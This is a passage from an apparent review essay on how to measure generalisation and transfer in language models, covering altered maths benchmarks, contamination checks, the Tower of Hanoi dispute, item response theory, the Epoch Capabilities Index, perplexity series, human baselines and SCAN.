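Here v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is how easy the problem's template is for the model. Including u stops the analysis from treating 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated problems. The effect of the variants, b, was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models.

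The variants also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the range similar. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so a problem containing 20 and 500 has a total of 1.3 + 2.7 = 4. After they allowed for this total, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a Python program to do the calculations, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

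A non-significant result does not prove that there was no drop, and 21 of 25 models would be unlikely to fall on the same side if each result were an independent coin toss. However, every model took the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score lower on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the two-sample test that critics prefer. Human scores on both sets, like those for GSM1k, would help settle the question.

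Newer models lose less accuracy when problems are altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered mathematics problems in 13 ways and found average losses of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some open models, including Qwen3, scored 0% on alterations that distorted the text or encoded it visually, although all the models coped fairly well with substituted words. The paper attributes the open models' failures to reasoning that is overfitted to ordinary formatting. But these models may have been unable to decode the questions, in which case a score of 0% does not show whether they could do the mathematics.

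Altered problems can leak into training data too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) notes that GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff of February 2025. Researchers can generate problems with new numbers, but those problems would still follow the public templates.

### Adding a clause that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause with a number that doesn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

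*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. On all 945 problems, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 problems whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, the drop was 0 to 2 points. One rejected clause gave last month's price for an item without making clear which price to use. The paper concluded that models had mostly made a reasonable guess that the extra information mattered.

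This is good evidence that bad test items can produce a large apparent failure. With 117 problems, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to rule out a drop close to GPT-4o's earlier 32 points. But the filter may have made the test too easy, because a language model chose which clauses to keep and may have removed the ones that confuse language models. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which makes this problem less likely but does not rule it out. Ambiguity also does not explain the wrong answer about Oliver, because the smaller kiwis still count as kiwis.

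*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) provides further evidence of improvement. It altered the same 100 problems in several ways and at several strengths. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had its performance collapse when the problems included distracting context.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

A bigger change is to keep the form of a task but replace one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eleven tasks, including addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. A model that only recalls base-10 sums will answer 89.

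The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and clearly worse in base 9, though far better than guessing. Results on the other tasks were similar, so the models of 2023 had learned something more general than a list of answers, but they relied heavily on the usual rules.

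The check controls for misunderstanding the instructions but not for practice. People who have added in base 10 all their lives are also slower and less accurate in base 9, which doesn't mean they cannot add. To interpret the drop, researchers need people's scores under both rules, preferably with the same time limit or number of attempts. The changed rule may also be less new to the model than it looks. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

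### Tests dated after training

A problem written after a model's training data were collected cannot be in those data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records when each programming contest problem was published, so that researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. DeepSeek's coding models from 2023, for example, did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones.

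A sudden fall in a model's score at its cutoff suggests contamination, but it could also mean that the contests became harder. One control, suggested by the comparison between Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, is to give the same problems to a second model with a later cutoff. If only the first model's score falls at its cutoff, harder problems are unlikely to be the cause. Contests also provide human scores, because many people attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

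A problem published after a model's training cutoff may still not be new to the model, because people who set contests reuse ideas and a very similar older problem may be on the web. The stated cutoff can also be misleading if it applies only to pretraining and the developer used newer material in later training. Dated tests also expire as newer models are trained on later data. Problems from 2025 were a clean test for a model from 2024 but not for most models of late 2026, so a comparison across years needs new problems each time and a way to check that they are equally hard.

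### Models with searchable training data

A few developers publish their training data along with the model, so others can search it for contamination. The search of Olmo 3's data for rewritten exercises shows how much a check for exact copies would miss.

Finding a copy of a test problem in the training data does not show that it raised the model's score. The developers of the Llemma mathematics models searched their own training data and found a very small number of GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues found that these models gave the GSM8K test set a high probability but scored only slightly lower on GSM1k. A more direct test would be to remove the copies, retrain the model and compare the scores. That is practical for small models but very expensive for large ones. The strongest commercial models also come without searchable training data, so this design controls contamination best in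 models that people may care about less.

### Small models trained on controlled data

Researchers can control everything a model has seen by training one from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using small networks and strings of letters. One rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and another moved each letter along the string, wrapping round at the end. The networks learned to apply two rules in turn and to output the intermediate string.

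The networks were almost perfect on combinations of rules from their training and close to 0% on combinations absent from it. They also failed on strings of a different length. The researchers concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails outside them. However, a small amount of fine-tuning on a new combination quickly restored the score. The networks therefore generalised badly without further training but learned the new combination easily, which is evidence of transfer if it took less data than training from scratch.

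*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a similar task. The model had to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or duplicating, to a string of Greek letters. Liang, Yuan and Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, so they controlled only the fine-tuning data. The table shows accuracy on tasks of different lengths after fine-tuning on one-step or three-step tasks. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total.

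| Fine-tuning data | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step tasks | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step tasks | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step tasks | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Their explanation is that writing the steps turns one unfamiliar task into several familiar ones. They prove a bound on the loss for the final answer:

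R_final ≤ (B · k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

T is the number of steps, R₁ to R_T are the average losses on each step taken alone, k is the number of tokens in a step, and B is the largest possible loss on one token. The bound holds because the final answer can be wrong only if the model makes a mistake at some step. A model can therefore succeed at a long task it has never seen if it is accurate enough at each step.

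The scores suggest that the steps were not all equally familiar to the model. At a constant error rate, 99.3% accuracy over three steps would become about 98% over nine. The actual figure was 79.3%, so single steps must have become less reliable in longer tasks, perhaps because the model had to copy longer lists of remaining operations. Liang and colleagues have a version of the bound with an extra term for steps that differ from those in training. Keeping track of the task also mattered. When they left the current string and the remaining operations out of the written steps in a related experiment, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85% to 68%.

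### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers can vary the difficulty of a puzzle even when they cannot control a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on steadily larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers took these results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to generalise.

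One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. The table assumes, for illustration, that a move takes ten tokens to write and that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
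|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 | practically 0% |

The limit on output was 64,000 tokens. On these assumptions, no model could write out the solution for 13 or more disks, even if it could work out every move. Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written with Claude Opus. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because the program appears in many textbooks.

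Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all get across if the boat holds only three people. The Apple researchers included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure.

These objections do not explain all the failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only a few thousand tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time.

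The sudden collapse was therefore partly a product of the set-up. Even the remaining failures are ambiguous, because a score that counts only perfect lists will fall steeply as the lists get longer, even if the model rarely slips. To separate slips from a failure to find the method, researchers can report the share of correct moves and the position of the first mistake. They should also run a solver on every puzzle and check that a correct answer fits within the output limit.

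### From small models to frontier ones

Experiments on small models can show what causes a failure, because researchers can change one part of the training data and retrain. But the evidence so far suggests that frontier models often do not fail in the same way. GPT-4o lost almost no accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, while several small models lost 6 points or more. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral removed test problems from the training data of its largest model only. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test.

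Zhao and colleagues' networks were far smaller than any commercial model and were trained only on strings of letters. Liang and colleagues' model was pretrained on a great deal of text before it was given the task, which may be why it did so much better on new combinations. The tasks and the training data also differed, so we cannot tell from these two studies how much pretraining helped.

Liang and colleagues aimed for conditions closer to ordinary use. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on problems from MetaMathQA, a large mathematics dataset, and tested them on GSM8K. When the training problems covered topics unlike GSM8K's, Llama scored 37.5% and Qwen 78.6%, compared with 39.1% and 79.2% when the problems were chosen at random. But MetaMathQA consists partly of rewritten GSM8K training problems, so even the selection least like GSM8K may have been close to the test.

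The causes of these results apply to other models better than the scores do. We can infer little about GPT-6.2 Astra from the 79.3% on nine-step tasks or from a small network's 0% on new combinations. But the finding that accuracy falls when a model stops recording the state of a task gives a prediction that outsiders can test on any commercial model. They can give the model new multi-step tasks, with and without room to write down the state, and compare the scores. They do not need access to the training data, because the model and the tasks are the same in both conditions.

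## Putting results from different tests, systems and years on one scale

Scores are directly comparable when one model does the same tasks under two conditions. A claim that transfer has improved since 2018 is harder to check, because almost no 2018 systems have been tested on 2026 benchmarks. For example, A3C averaged 0.6 points in Breakout with the raised paddle, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. These two numbers do not show how much better Astra is, because the games, scoring rules and reference points all differ.

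Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) describes how models soon learn to ace a test, and someone then writes a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Giving every system the same test doesn't solve this, because a test that is far too hard or too easy for two systems can't show which is more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

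Researchers also choose different baselines, such as a system's own score on unaltered questions, a rival system's score or the scores of first-time human players. A result of "50% of the baseline" would mean something different in each case.

### Linking two tests through a shared system

*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, can place students on one scale even if they sat different exams. Its two-parameter version is

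P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a test-taker gets an item, such as a question, right.
- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. If θ = b, then P is 50%.
- a is the slope, which sets how quickly P rises as ability passes difficulty.

Rearranging the formula gives θ − b = logit(P)/a, so a score shows how far a system's ability lies above or below a test's difficulty.

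Suppose system X, from 2018, took only an old test and scored 30%. System Z, from 2026, took only a new test and scored 70%. System Y took both, and scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. We can treat each test as a single item with a slope of 1. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the old test's difficulty to 0.

1. X's ability is logit(0.30) = −0.85.
2. Y's ability is logit(0.80) = 1.39.
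3. Y's 20% on the new test puts Y 1.39 below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 2.77.
4. Z's 70% puts Z 0.85 above that difficulty, so Z's ability is 3.62.

Z is 4.47 units above X, although the two were never run on the same test. The model also predicts that Z would score 97% on the old test and X would score 3% on the new one. Anyone who can still run the systems can check these predictions.

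The link depends on Y's scores being accurate. If contamination had raised Y's score on the old test from 60% to 80%, Z's true ability would be 2.64 instead of 3.62, even though Z's own result was sound. The link also depends on the tests' slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, Z's ability would be 2.50. The slope cannot be estimated from one shared system, so a reliable link needs several. Their scores should be far from 0% and 100%, where small changes in a score mean large changes in estimated ability.

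### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores and treating each benchmark as one item. Their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI updates as new results arrive.

The original version used a least-squares fit. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Bayesian statistics to estimate every ability, difficulty and slope together, and gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a score. To limit ceiling and floor effects, it includes a model only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 fixes the scale.

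An ECI value means little until someone converts it back into expected scores. The table shows expected scores for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A rise of 10 ECI points corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

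The index shares the faults of the benchmarks behind it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks, which inflates the model's ECI. Developers may also publish only flattering scores, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. A model's ECI can change when other models' results are added, even if its own results stay the same. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

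### Scales based on what a question demands

The ECI infers a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates individual questions, using rubrics for 18 demands, each with levels from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long it takes to answer). The volume rating separates long tasks from hard ones, which the Tower of Hanoi scores did not do.

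GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings closely matched levels that five people had agreed on. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, and its average accuracy was 62% on the roughly 3,800 questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

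That stability helps with comparisons across years. Adding a new model to the ECI can change the older models' scores, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers alone. The levels still depend on the rubrics and on the model that applies them, so a later study should use the same annotating model or check that a new one agrees with it.

The scales also help predict results. A model with a logical-reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however high its knowledge scores are. For finer predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each language model to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the 18 levels and the chance of guessing right. On new questions from familiar tasks, these classifiers separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and their probabilities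 were closer to the actual success rates. On tasks and benchmarks missing from their training, they did substantially better than embedding-based classifiers and fine-tuned language models.

That is evidence that the predictions generalise, but not that the language models do, because a model that fails every unfamiliar task is easy to predict. The atypicality scale doesn't show whether the models generalise either, since GPT-4o has no access to commercial models' training data. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) still used the same version of the scales, 1.0, in February 2026. That version covers only text, and few of its questions make high demands on spatial or social reasoning.

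### OpenAI's perplexity series

Perplexity avoids the need to replace tests, because the same text can be used to measure many generations of models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed it as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI had measured the perplexity of 13 of its base models, which are pretrained but not trained further, on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

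Log-perplexity is the average negative log probability per token, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the series. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. In a LessWrong forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to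 scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once.

Equal drops in log-perplexity do not mean equal progress, because some of the text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Nobody knows how low a perfect model's log-perplexity would be. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable log-perplexity, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would remove 40%.

Comparisons between companies also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a line of code a total negative log probability of 3.6. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the line into four tokens and 1.20 if it splits it into three, although the prediction is equally good. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the series may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between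 GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft suggests bits per byte, which divides by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens.

The series shows that OpenAI's base models have become better at predicting unseen code. This is generalisation, though it may be largely in-distribution, depending on how much similar code was in the pretraining data. The series does not measure transfer, because it has no matching model that lacks some part of the pretraining. A lower score could come from more code, cleaner code or a larger network. OpenAI calls code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. To measure transfer with perplexity, researchers would have to change the source data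 and keep the target fixed, as Hernandez and colleagues did with English text and Python.

Perplexity also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer made this objection in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind it, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

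| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale reinforcement learning. They may include transfer, but some of the 22 points probably reflect direct practice, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models science and coding, which benchmarks often test. Scores from Anthropic's version of the index also can't be compared with Epoch AI's public scores. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference entry, Anthropic's version draws mostly on internal benchmarks and has few links to the public data.

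### Why a general factor is not evidence of transfer

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Statisticians call the shared part of such scores a *general factor*. The ECI relies on it, and so does earlier work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), which relates models' performance to the computing power used in training. Developers train stronger models on more data from every subject, which would produce a general factor even if nothing transferred between subjects, so a general factor alone is not evidence of transfer.

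In this invented example, training on one subject never helps with the other:

| Model | Mathematics examples | Law examples | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million | 1 million | 40% | 35% |
| Medium | 10 million | 10 million | 60% | 55% |
| Large | 100 million | 100 million | 80% | 75% |

The two scores correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to describe each model. To find out whether training on mathematics helps with law, someone has to train a fourth model on 100 million mathematics examples and only 1 million law examples. A law score of 35% would mean that nothing transferred, while 50% would mean that the extra mathematics raised its law score by 15 points.

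Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, similarly intervened on training by training small models with different combinations of public methods and public datasets from between 2019 and 2025. Because the data varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. At the largest scale they tested, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This separates the effects of data and methods, which had always improved together, but it still doesn't isolate transfer, because the newer datasets may teach more general skills or may contain more text that resembles the benchmarks.

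When retraining is impossible, researchers can look at the *residual*, the difference between a model's score on a test and the score that its general ability predicts. Effective robustness is also a residual, with in-distribution accuracy as the predictor. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat these results as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

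A high residual in a subject the developer trained for is therefore a sign of specialisation. A high residual in a subject that the extra training left out would be better evidence of transfer, provided that no data from that subject was included by accident. However, residuals cannot detect the broadest possible transfer. If training on mathematics improved every benchmark equally, the general ability would rise and the residuals would not change. Only a comparison with a model that lacked the mathematics training would reveal the transfer.

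### Choosing the human reference

Expressing scores as a percentage of human performance can put results from different years on one scale, but the percentage depends on which people researchers choose. Suppose a system scores 60% on a medical test. If the public averages 40%, general doctors 75% and specialists 90%, the system reaches 150%, 80% or 67% of human performance, depending on the group. ARC Prize's switch to a less demanding human reference changed scores in the same way. The right group depends on the claim being tested. It is specialists for a claim about replacing specialists, and people new to the tasks for a claim about learning unfamiliar tasks.

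METR records how long human experts take over each task, rather than how well they score, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this *time horizon* as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there were too few tasks of that difficulty or above to find its limit.

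Time horizons also depend on which experts are timed. A repair that takes an engineer one hour in a familiar codebase might take an outsider four. If METR timed outsiders on every task, all horizons would be four times as long, but the growth rate would stay the same. If it timed outsiders on the older, easier tasks and insiders on the newer ones, the measured growth in horizons would be four times too small.

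Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), disputes that the time a task takes people measures how difficult it is for a machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator almost no time. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so the time horizon tracks something that benchmarks share. But a general factor would also produce that agreement, so the result doesn't show that a task is twice as hard for a model if it takes people twice as long.

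Adding people to an item response model as extra test-takers does not solve this problem. The leading models of March 2026 failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 games that some first-time players had finished, yet the same models could already do mathematics and programming that most people cannot. A single difficulty value for those games could not have fitted both people and models.

### What a report must state

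The template for a testable claim covers the system, training, budget, reference, target and distance. Other researchers need some further details before they can link a result to their own. At a minimum, a report should give:

- *The system:* its exact version, harness and reasoning settings, and whether it is a base model or has had further training.
- *The training:* what is known about the data and, for a claim about transfer, exactly how the baseline's training differed.
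- *The adaptation budget:* the examples, attempts, actions and computation allowed, with the cost.
- *The test:* its version and date, the number of items, the scoring rule, the score from guessing, the distance from the training data, and the result of any search for contamination.
- *The raw scores:* every score before and after the shift or the extra training, with margins of error. A drop, ratio or index on its own is not enough. Results for each item also let others fit an item response model.
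- *The human reference:* who the people were, how many took part, their experience, pay and time limit, and whether the reference is their average, their median or the best result.
- *The link to earlier work:* scores on the same test from at least two older systems that also took an earlier test, with neither close to the floor or the ceiling on either test.
- *For an index:* the benchmarks behind it, the date of the calculation, and the range of plausible values.
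- *For perplexity:* the held-out text, the tokenizer, and the figure in bits per byte.

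## Scoring earlier expectations against current language models

Scoring an old expectation means settling its exact wording, deciding whether it described the systems of its day or predicted later ones, and turning it into a measurement. Four expectations are worth scoring because people still cite them. Two date from 2018: Marcus's claim, and Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's finding that recurrent networks (which read a sentence one word at a time) could not combine familiar words in new ways. The other two are the pessimists' view of generalisation in Cremer's interviews and Marcus's restatements of 2022 and 2024.

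### Changed games and distractor sentences

Marcus based the 2018 claim mainly on altered versions of Breakout and on reading tests with distractor sentences. No one appears to have rerun either test on a language model from 2026.

Two reruns of Breakout would be useful. Training A3C again would take little compute today and would supply the missing score on the ordinary game. Testing a current model on the version with the raised paddle would test Marcus's claim as a forecast. The nearest substitute for that second rerun is ARC-AGI-3, but its games are new to the player, whereas Marcus's point was about a small change to a game the system had already practised.

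The nearest substitute for the distractor test is to add irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems. Once researchers had removed the ambiguous clauses, the remaining ones lowered the scores of GPT-4o and two Claude models by at most 2 points. A proper rerun of the reading test would need new passages and distractors, because the originals have been public since 2017. It would also need a human baseline scored by the same rule.

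The fragility version of the claim, with its illustrative threshold of 80%, was not true of every network even in 2018. PNASNet, one of the best image classifiers of the time, kept 87% of its accuracy on ImageNetV2. The sixteen reading systems kept 48% of their average score. The networks date from the same period, so whether the claim holds depends on which changes count as minor.

The version about saved examples did worse. It holds only if a pretrained network needs more than 50% of the data that a network trained from scratch would need. In the example from Hernandez and colleagues' formula, a network pretrained on English text needed only about 0.2% as much Python as one trained from scratch. This example covers one pair of tasks, and pretraining did not help at every budget.

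### SCAN

Marcus also cited Lake and Baroni, who had reported that recurrent neural networks (RNNs) "fail spectacularly" when generalization requires systematic compositional skills. The published version of that work, *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,900 commands in a tiny invented language that the network has to translate into lists of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn followed by a jump, repeated four times.

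The rules never change. What Lake and Baroni varied was the split, meaning which commands they kept back for the test:

- In the *random split*, the test commands are an arbitrary sample.
- In the *jump split*, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training, along with every kind of command for the other verbs. The test consists of combinations such as "jump twice".
- In the *length split*, the network trains on commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test commands need 24 to 48.

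A person who knows "walk twice" and then learns "jump" can immediately follow "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, the best network got 1.2% of the longer commands containing it right. When they isolated "turn left" in the same way, the best result was about 90%, likely because the left-turn action also appears in commands such as "walk left", so the network had already been trained to produce it in many positions. Although the two splits look equally hard, the "jump" test was much further from the training data.

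Two later approaches reached high scores by different routes.

| Split | Best recurrent network, 2018 | Least-to-most prompting, 2022 | Meta-learning, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% | – | – |
| Jump | 1.2% | at least 99% | at least 99.7% |
| Length | 20.8% | 99.7% | 0% |

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a prompt to show an OpenAI model trained on text and code how to break a long command into shorter ones. For "jump around left thrice", the model first translates "jump left", then "jump around left", then the whole command, and each answer is added to the prompt before the next step. Fourteen worked translations were enough for this method to work. With ordinary step-by-step examples, the same model scored about 16% on the length split.

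Memorisation is a weak explanation for the result. The model may have seen SCAN, which had been on the web for years, but memorised answers would have helped with both prompts, and one of them failed. A stronger objection is that the model had already learned what "twice" means. Lake and Baroni tested what a network learns from SCAN alone, so a result from a model pretrained on English and code doesn't answer their question. The model also wrote repetitions as short Python expressions, which an ordinary script then expanded into actions. This raises the same question as the dispute about harnesses, which is whether such a system still counts as deep learning alone.

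Lake and Baroni's later paper, *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), used a standard transformer, the network design behind current language models, but changed the training so that each round shuffled what the words meant. In one round "jump" might mean the walking action, and the network had to infer this from a few examples and apply it to a new command. Many such rounds gave it practice in composition itself, and it got almost all of the jump split right. It still failed every test in the length split, because no round had taught it to produce longer outputs than it had seen.

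The 2018 finding still holds for recurrent networks that learn from SCAN in the ordinary way, but it is not a limit on neural networks in general. In the 2023 study, the researchers overcame the failure by adding the missing skill to the training distribution. In 2025, small networks trained only on strings of letters still failed on unseen combinations of rules.

### The pessimists in Cremer's interviews

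The pessimists gave no numbers to compare current results with. Their most measurable complaint was that deep learning needed a disproportionate amount of extra data for each new feature, and that only new algorithms could fix this. Cremer finished the interviews in early 2020, just before GPT-3 was released.

The complaint that deep learning needs too much data can refer to data for the target task or to all the data used in training. The first version has turned out wrong for many tasks. On SCAN, for instance, fourteen examples replaced more than ten thousand training commands. The second version has held up much better, because a current model needs few examples of a new task only after pretraining on more text than any person could read. Pessimists could fairly say that the data requirement has moved to an earlier stage.

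One pessimist said that deep learning works well given "large amounts of labelled data", fairly well-defined tasks and a lot of computing power, and that many tasks people care about don't meet these conditions. The claim about labelled data has held up poorly, since pretraining needs no labels. Critics of language models in late 2026 make an argument similar to the one about well-defined tasks.

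### Marcus's restatements of 2022 and 2024

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that deep networks were excellent at interpolating between examples but likely to "stumble when confronted with novelty". He also argued that scaling, meaning more data and larger networks, might already be reaching diminishing returns, and that AI would need symbols, which are explicit codes that a program manipulates by rules, as in algebra.

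The main experimental evidence in Marcus's essay was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that the networks lost because the game builds a new dungeon each time. But the same generator builds the dungeons for training and testing, so the contest measured in-distribution generalisation. Losing on new dungeons in a familiar game is a serious weakness, but not the one the essay used the contest to illustrate. Nobody appears to have rerun the contest with a 2026 model under the same rules.

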